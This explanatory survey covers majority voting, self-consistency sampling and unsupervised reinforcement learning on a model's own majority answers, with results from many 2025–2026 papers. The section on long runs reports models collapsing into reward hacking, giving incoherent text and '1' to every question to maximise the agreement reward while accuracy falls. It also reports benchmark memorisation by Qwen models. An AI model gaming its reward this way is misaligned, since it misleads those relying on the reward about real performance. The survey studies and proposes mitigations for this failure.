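| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small on GPQA, where voting itself gains little.

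### Two questions followed through training

Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two possible answers. It gives the right answer to question A 60% of the time and to question B 40% of the time. A majority vote over many samples is therefore right on A and wrong on B.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what a round of training does to each question taken by itself. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full round changes its odds to

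e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Real updates go only part of the way. For this example, let each round double the odds.

| Rounds | Right on A | Right on B | Agreement rate on each | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 86% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 98% | 50% |
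| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |

Average accuracy across A and B stays the same, because A gains exactly what B loses. But most benchmarks contain more questions like A, so a model can improve without labels. With four questions like A for every one like B, single-sample accuracy would rise from 56% towards 80%, which is what a majority vote over many samples would have scored before training.

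The improvement comes with a loss on B. Before training, ten samples would include the right answer at least once 99.4% of the time. After five rounds they include it 19% of the time, and after ten rounds less than 1%, so even a perfect verifier would seldom find a right answer to select. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of loss.

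Agreement also becomes less informative. Suppose the model initially answers a third question correctly 90% of the time. Its higher agreement rate would at first distinguish it from B, but after ten rounds almost all of the model's samples agree on each of the three questions.

He and colleagues prove that this process ends with the model always giving its initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result. The majority can change by chance, since a vote over 64 samples would pick the right answer to B about 5% of the time in the first round.

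He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency to be right or wrong. On the other three, the model changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

### Can training beat the starting vote?

In the two-question example, training can't do better than the vote, but Zuo and colleagues found that it did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vote over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training, while a single sample was right on 83.4% afterwards.

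A larger vote doesn't close the gap. He and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, took votes over 1,024 samples from the untrained model. These scored 50.8%, compared with 68.1% for a single sample after training. (They label this comparison AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

Some of this gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. Zuo and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Before training, it got 25.9% of the easiest problems right but 36.3% of the medium ones, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was limiting its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2%.

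A better prompt might have produced part of the improvement from this training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given worked examples in its prompt.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a clearer picture in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* because almost none of their test problems were in the training set. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with majority labels and once with true labels, and tested both versions on MATH-500.

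| Training labels | Gain for one sample | Gain for a vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answers | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

With majority labels, nearly all the improvement was in single samples, whose accuracy rose toward that of the majority vote. The vote also improved a little. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems. Training corrected 13 of those, about three times as many as redrawing the samples would have changed.

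### How wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the model using the same weights for every question. Each training step adds up the weight changes from a batch of questions. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction because the same methods help with many problems, while wrong labels push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel.

In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong, but they estimate that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. The two-question example leaves out this effect because it treats each question separately.

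The cancellation depends on the errors being unrelated. Wilson and colleagues tested this on a smaller Qwen3 model by corrupting 20% of the true rewards. The expected update kept its direction when they chose the rewards at random, but its alignment with the true update fell from about 1 to 0.29 when they chose them by answer length. They expect majority labels to fail in the same way when the same misconception affects many questions.

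Zuo and colleagues give another reason why wrong labels do limited harm, which they call a "lucky hit". If the majority answer used as the label is wrong, a sample with a different wrong answer still gets the correct reward of 0. Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

That second figure can be high even when every rewarded answer is wrong. Suppose 64 samples contain ten copies of a wrong majority answer, five right answers and 49 other wrong ones. The 49 correctly receive no reward, so 77% of the rewards are correct, but the ten samples that earn a reward are all wrong. *TRUER* (2026) examined a run on MATH-500, in which rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the incorrect rewards late in training.

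### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using rewards that contain little or no information about which answers are right. They tested it on MATH-500, which was separate from the training problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
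| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |

In the third row, which is the most striking for this subject, Shao and colleagues kept only questions whose majority answer was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that answer. The model still improved almost as much as it did with correct labels.

Random rewards alone produced 79% of the gain from majority labels on this model, so a large gain doesn't show that the model learned anything from the majority labels. The two effects may not add up, but a study that credits its gains to agreement should at least report a run with random rewards for comparison.

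Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. The model's answers were right 60.9% of the time with such code and 28.0% without, and training raised the share of answers that used it from 65% to over 90%. In a 2026 revision, they attribute this increase to a step in the training algorithm that limits the size of updates and can amplify the model's existing habits.

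Memorised test questions are another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for true labels on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

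Random rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. Shao and colleagues also reran test-time reinforcement learning on ten models and found strong gains for the Qwen models but often none for the others. This is hard to reconcile with Llama-3.1-8B's 15-point gain on MATH-500 in the original paper, though the set-ups may differ.

Still, majority labels seem to carry information. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that different rewards would produce in five Qwen and Llama models. Majority labels pushed the weights in the same average direction as true labels, but random rewards did not.

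### How long runs collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues followed such training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its majority answers to three sets of problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. With two of the training sets, the model reached about the same peak accuracy as it did when trained on true labels.

On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true labels, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model was answering every question with incoherent text followed by "1".

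*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) measured a similar collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Over the last 50 steps, the average reward rose from 1.35 to nearly 2, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, almost every answer was "1", which was the right answer to about 2.4% of the questions.

Strengthening each question's own majority answer can't explain such a fall, because if questions didn't affect one another, accuracy would settle at the share of questions whose majority answer was right. But the reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum, and this behavior can spread between questions through the shared weights. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tested this by removing the component of the updates that the questions had in common. This prevented the collapse, and restoring the component caused it.

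A model trained on its own majority answers is less likely to collapse when the training set is small. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO, and training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This may be why test-time training on the 30 AIME problems holds up. Drawing more samples per question made training less stable. It collapsed within 220 steps with 16 samples and within 180 with 32, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

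### Delaying the collapse

A small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset with its true labels and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked, which was close to the best stopping point for the other tests. They also tried training only on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most. This method needs no known answers, and it prevented collapse over three passes through the data.

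Another remedy is to take all the majority labels from the model before training starts and keep them fixed, so that a drifting model can't change its own targets. Shafayat and colleagues found this more stable and about as accurate. But Wilson and colleagues found that although fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, they produced much less of the useful update.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the labels unchanged but stops the reward from acting directly on the final answer's tokens, so training can strengthen only the reasoning before the answer. This reduced the drift towards "1".

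*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of the majority labels declines steadily before the sudden fall in performance. Ignoring the wrong labels kept training stable, but identifying them required the true answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses external tools to check answers before the majority vote sets the reward, so a common wrong answer can lose the vote.

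## How many samples are worth drawing, and how should agreement be read?

The number of samples worth drawing depends on their purpose. A handful will often identify a clear favourite among the answers. Measuring a model's average accuracy takes more questions rather than more samples per question. A search for one right answer can use thousands of samples if a verifier can recognise that answer. The agreement rate can be read as a probability of being right only after someone has compared it with accuracy on similar questions with known answers.

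### Different purposes need different numbers

Someone who wants the modal answer can stop once the leader is clearly ahead of the runner-up. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, estimate that a cautious stopping rule needs about

2(p₁ + p₂) ln(1/ε) / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples, where ε is the acceptable chance of choosing the wrong leader. With ε = 5%, that is about 60 samples if the top two answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, but about 2,000 if they have 45% and 40%.

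To estimate a model's average accuracy, it is better to ask new questions than to repeat old ones, because samples from the same question are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, asking 100 questions ten times each gives a margin of error 2.3 times as large as asking 1,000 questions once each.

Measuring a model's consistency requires asking it the same question repeatedly. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) studies how to estimate the average chance that a sample differs from the model's usual answer to a yes/no question. For a total of 10,000 samples, Nowak's formula gives about 63 questions with 160 samples each.

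To measure the accuracy of a vote, researchers also have to record which wrong answers matched. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 samples, eight of them right. A vote over nine samples drawn at random from the 20 is right 20.5% of the time if the twelve wrong samples all agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

If a verifier is available, only one sample needs to be right. A 95% chance of this requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) samples, where p is the probability that a sample is right. That is about 30 samples for p = 10%, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

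### Stopping when the leader is clear

Most early work on self-consistency drew a fixed number of samples, such as 40, for every question. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks the counts after each sample. It starts by treating every split between the top two answers as equally likely, then uses the counts to calculate the probability that the model tends to give the leading answer more often than the runner-up. Sampling stops once this probability exceeds 95%.

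When the first n samples all agree, that probability is 1 − (1/2)^(n+1). It is 93.8% after three samples and 96.9% after four, so the rule stops sampling after four. If the top two answers have four votes each, the probability is 50%, and sampling continues.

Across 17 sets of questions and three models, the method used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. GPT-3.5 needed an average of 10 samples instead of 40. These models are old, but newer methods build on the idea. The method in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses the model's confidence, and it used about 70% less compute than self-consistency for a small Gemma model on GSM8K.

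Stopping early is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. If the model repeats the same error in every sample, sampling also stops after four, so the stopping rule draws the fewest samples for the mistakes that are hardest to detect.

The 95% also isn't a guarantee for each question. If the top two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the rule has about a 6% chance of stopping on the less likely one within the first seven samples, and later checks increase that chance.

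### What a statistical guarantee covers

Newer methods limit the chance of misidentifying the model's most likely answer, however often someone checks the counts. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) does this with a calculation that works like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that one answer, chosen in advance, is more likely than a rival. She gains 50% each time a sample gives her answer and loses 50% each time one gives the rival. If her answer isn't more likely, her money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight samples in a row for her answer would take her past $20. The full method also has to rule out answers that haven't appeared yet.

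This certifies that the answer is the model's most probable one, which Ota and colleagues call "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". They suggest using the certificate in emergency rooms, where a model might score how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A certificate could show that "not urgent" is the model's most probable score for a patient who is having a heart attack.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan offer a similar certificate. Their proof shows only that the majority vote matches the model's most probable answer, although at one point they describe the certificate as ensuring that the vote is "correct". On MATH-500, with a limit of 100 samples and ε = 10%, their rule used an average of 75 samples per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vote was right on 62.2% of the problems, the same as with all 100 samples.

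*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction for confidence scores. Without any known correct answers, its method can adjust a score to match how often the model's answers agree with each other, but treating the adjusted score as the probability of being right requires a further assumption.

### Spreading samples over many questions

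When a fixed budget is split across many questions, some questions should get more samples than others. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* calculates how many each should get, assuming that the chance of missing the modal answer after x samples is e^(−mx), where m = (√p₁ − √p₂)² and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers.

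Averaged over the kinds of dataset the paper models, this error falls roughly as 1/√x, where x is the number of samples per question, so quadrupling the samples halves it. If someone knew m for every question and divided the samples optimally, doubling the average number per question would halve the error.

The best division gives a question ln(m/λ)/m samples if m is above a cutoff λ, and none otherwise. The budget determines λ. The table shows the result for λ = 0.001.

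| Probabilities of the top two answers | Samples |
|---|---|
| 81% and 16% | 22 |
| 49% and 36% | 230 |
| 45% and 41% | 0 |

A question gets more samples the more evenly the model is split between its leading answers, until the split is so even that the samples would be more useful on other questions. Difficulty here means how undecided the model is, so a question counts as easy if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

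In practice, nobody knows these probabilities beforehand. The paper's method, Blend-ASC, estimates them as it goes and usually gives the next sample to the question whose leading answer is least certain. At a temperature of 0.8, it matched the results of 64 samples per question with 6.8 times fewer samples, compared with 5.9 times fewer for a version of Adaptive-Consistency. At a temperature of 1.0, the figures were 3.1 and 2.6. These results cover only questions whose modal answer was right, so they leave out the questions on which more samples make the vote worse.

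### Turning agreement into a probability

To find out how often an answer with 90% agreement is right, a user needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones she will ask. She draws the same number of samples for each question, groups the questions by agreement rate, and counts how often the majority answer was right in each group. The counts below are invented and assume 500 questions with ten samples each.

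| Samples that agree | Questions | Majority answer right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 170 | 85% | 79–89% |
| 8 or 9 | 120 | 84 | 70% | 61–77% |
| 6 or 7 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 5 or fewer | 80 | 24 | 30% | 21–41% |

If all ten samples agree on a new question of the same kind, the answer has about an 85% chance of being right. A user who needs 95% needs a check from outside the model, because she can't require more agreement than ten out of ten.

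Even a small set of questions with known answers can help. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples were enough to make Llama-3.1-8B's confidence scores substantially more accurate, although those scores came from token probabilities rather than agreement. Larger sets are better, since even with 200 questions in one group, the interval in the table is ten points wide.

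### When the table stops applying

The table applies to one model, prompt, temperature and number of samples, so changing any of these requires a new table. It also depends on how hard the questions are. In the invented data, the majority answer was right on 328 of the 500 questions. All ten samples agreed on 52% of the questions the majority got right and 17% of those it got wrong. If these two rates stayed the same on a harder set, where the majority was right only 40% of the time, unanimous answers would be right 66% of the time instead of 85%.

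*Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses questions with known answers to set thresholds for when a model should answer and when it should abstain, so that errors stay below a chosen rate. With thresholds from an easier dataset, two models made several times too many errors on a harder one. With thresholds from the harder dataset, they abstained too often on the easier one. Resetting the thresholds with 25 questions from the new dataset brought errors back below the chosen rate in every case, although the models then answered fewer questions. With a 5% limit on errors, the method always abstained for one model on hard mathematics problems because too many of its unanimous answers were wrong.

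A table made for one model may also mislead for another. Althoubi trained a confidence score on Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3 models. The average gap between the score and actual accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a score trained on Olmo.

The answer format also matters, because some right answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses. Althoubi assumes that the model either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the four options, and on that basis estimates that 53% of Gemma-3-12B's right answers on GPQA Diamond were lucky guesses. A table made from open-ended problems would not account for such guesses.

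### Giving confident samples more weight

A plain vote counts a careful solution and a confused one equally. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tried to improve on this with a method called CISC:

1. The model answers the question several times.
2. For each answer, the software obtains P(True), the probability c that the model gives to the answer being right.
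3. Each answer gets a weight of e^(c/T), where T is a constant that the researchers tune on questions with known answers.
4. The answer with the largest total weight wins.

Suppose three samples answer 26 with c = 0.6 and two answer 18 with c = 0.9. If T = 0.3, each 26 has a weight of 7.4 and each 18 has a weight of 20.1, so 18 wins by 40.2 to 22.2.

Across nine models from 2024 and four sets of questions, a weighted vote over ten samples was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6, so it needed 46% fewer samples. When both methods used ten samples, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms. Such a small gain can replace many samples because accuracy rises slowly after the first few, so a plain vote needs many more to catch up.

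In tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the best-calibrated confidence score was the least useful for weighting sampled answers. A score can be well calibrated by giving 0.95 to every answer on easy questions and 0.05 to every answer on hard ones, but it then weights all answers to the same question equally, so it can't help choose between them. When the researchers compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, their best score was higher for the right one 62% of the time.

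In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) weight samples and also discard some. Their method, DeepConf, measures confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities are in different parts of the reasoning. The table compares a plain vote over 512 samples with two versions of the method. One weights all the samples by average confidence, and the other keeps only the 10% with the most confident endings, then weights those.

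| Model and competition | Plain vote | Weighting only | Best 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting samples without discarding any changed almost nothing. Discarding samples helped DeepSeek-8B a great deal, but it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the widely quoted rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to about one problem. The clearer benefit may be reduced computation, since a version that abandons unpromising samples partway through generated up to 84.7% fewer tokens.

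Althoubi's results are consistent with this. None of the 280 combinations tested significantly beat a plain vote after correction for multiple comparisons. Before correction, only five reached the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. Where the weighted and plain votes differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

Althoubi's test could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Taubenfeld and colleagues found. They averaged over thousands of questions per dataset, while Althoubi tested each combination separately on 83 to 500 problems, with eight samples per problem. The two kinds of vote differed on about 1.5% of problems, or roughly eight out of 500. Even if weighting had been right on all eight, a sign test would not have reached significance after correction for 280 comparisons. The result therefore shows that weighting rarely matters with eight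 samples, but it doesn't rule out that weighting sometimes helps. It also doesn't apply to DeepConf's larger gains, because the test left out methods that discard samples.

### Deciding when to vote at all

Voting is unnecessary on some questions, and on others it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, measured how much a model could gain by voting only where it helps. They used two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each in a standard and a compressed version, on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500. For each problem, they compared one answer at temperature 0 with a vote over five samples.

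A perfect gate would use the answer key to vote only when the vote would correct a wrong first answer. In calculations, it reached 109% to 174% of the accuracy of voting on every problem, with 23% to 30% of the compute. In the case with the largest relative gain, the perfect gate was right on 16.5% of the problems and voting on every problem was right on 9.5%. The difference in accuracy equals the share of problems on which the vote replaced a right first answer with a wrong one, which ranged from 3% to 10.5% across the models and datasets.

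A practical gate has to determine whether to use voting without knowing the correct answer. Yang and colleagues based theirs on the model's confidence in its first answer and, in most cases, simple features such as the length of the question. They set it to skip as many votes as possible while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of voting on every question. It removed 36% to 79% of the compute and kept 98.1% to 98.8% of the accuracy, but the lower ends of the confidence intervals for accuracy fall between 76% and 86%. They also chose the threshold on the same problems they reported results on, which makes the results look slightly too good.

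For Qwen, the practical gate was hardly better than never voting. Qwen's first answers alone reached 95% of the accuracy of always voting in the standard version and 97% in the compressed one, with a fifth of the compute. The gate was more useful for Gemma, whose first answers reached only 83% to 85% of its accuracy with constant voting. Bahuguna's attempt to use agreement as a gate had also saved samples without improving accuracy.

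Part of the harm from voting may come from drawing too few samples. The standard version of Qwen gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, so two matching answers were often enough to win. In 80% to 90% of cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two votes. When answers vary this much, five samples often can't show which one the model gives most often. Yang and colleagues expect voting over more samples to do less harm, but they didn't test this.
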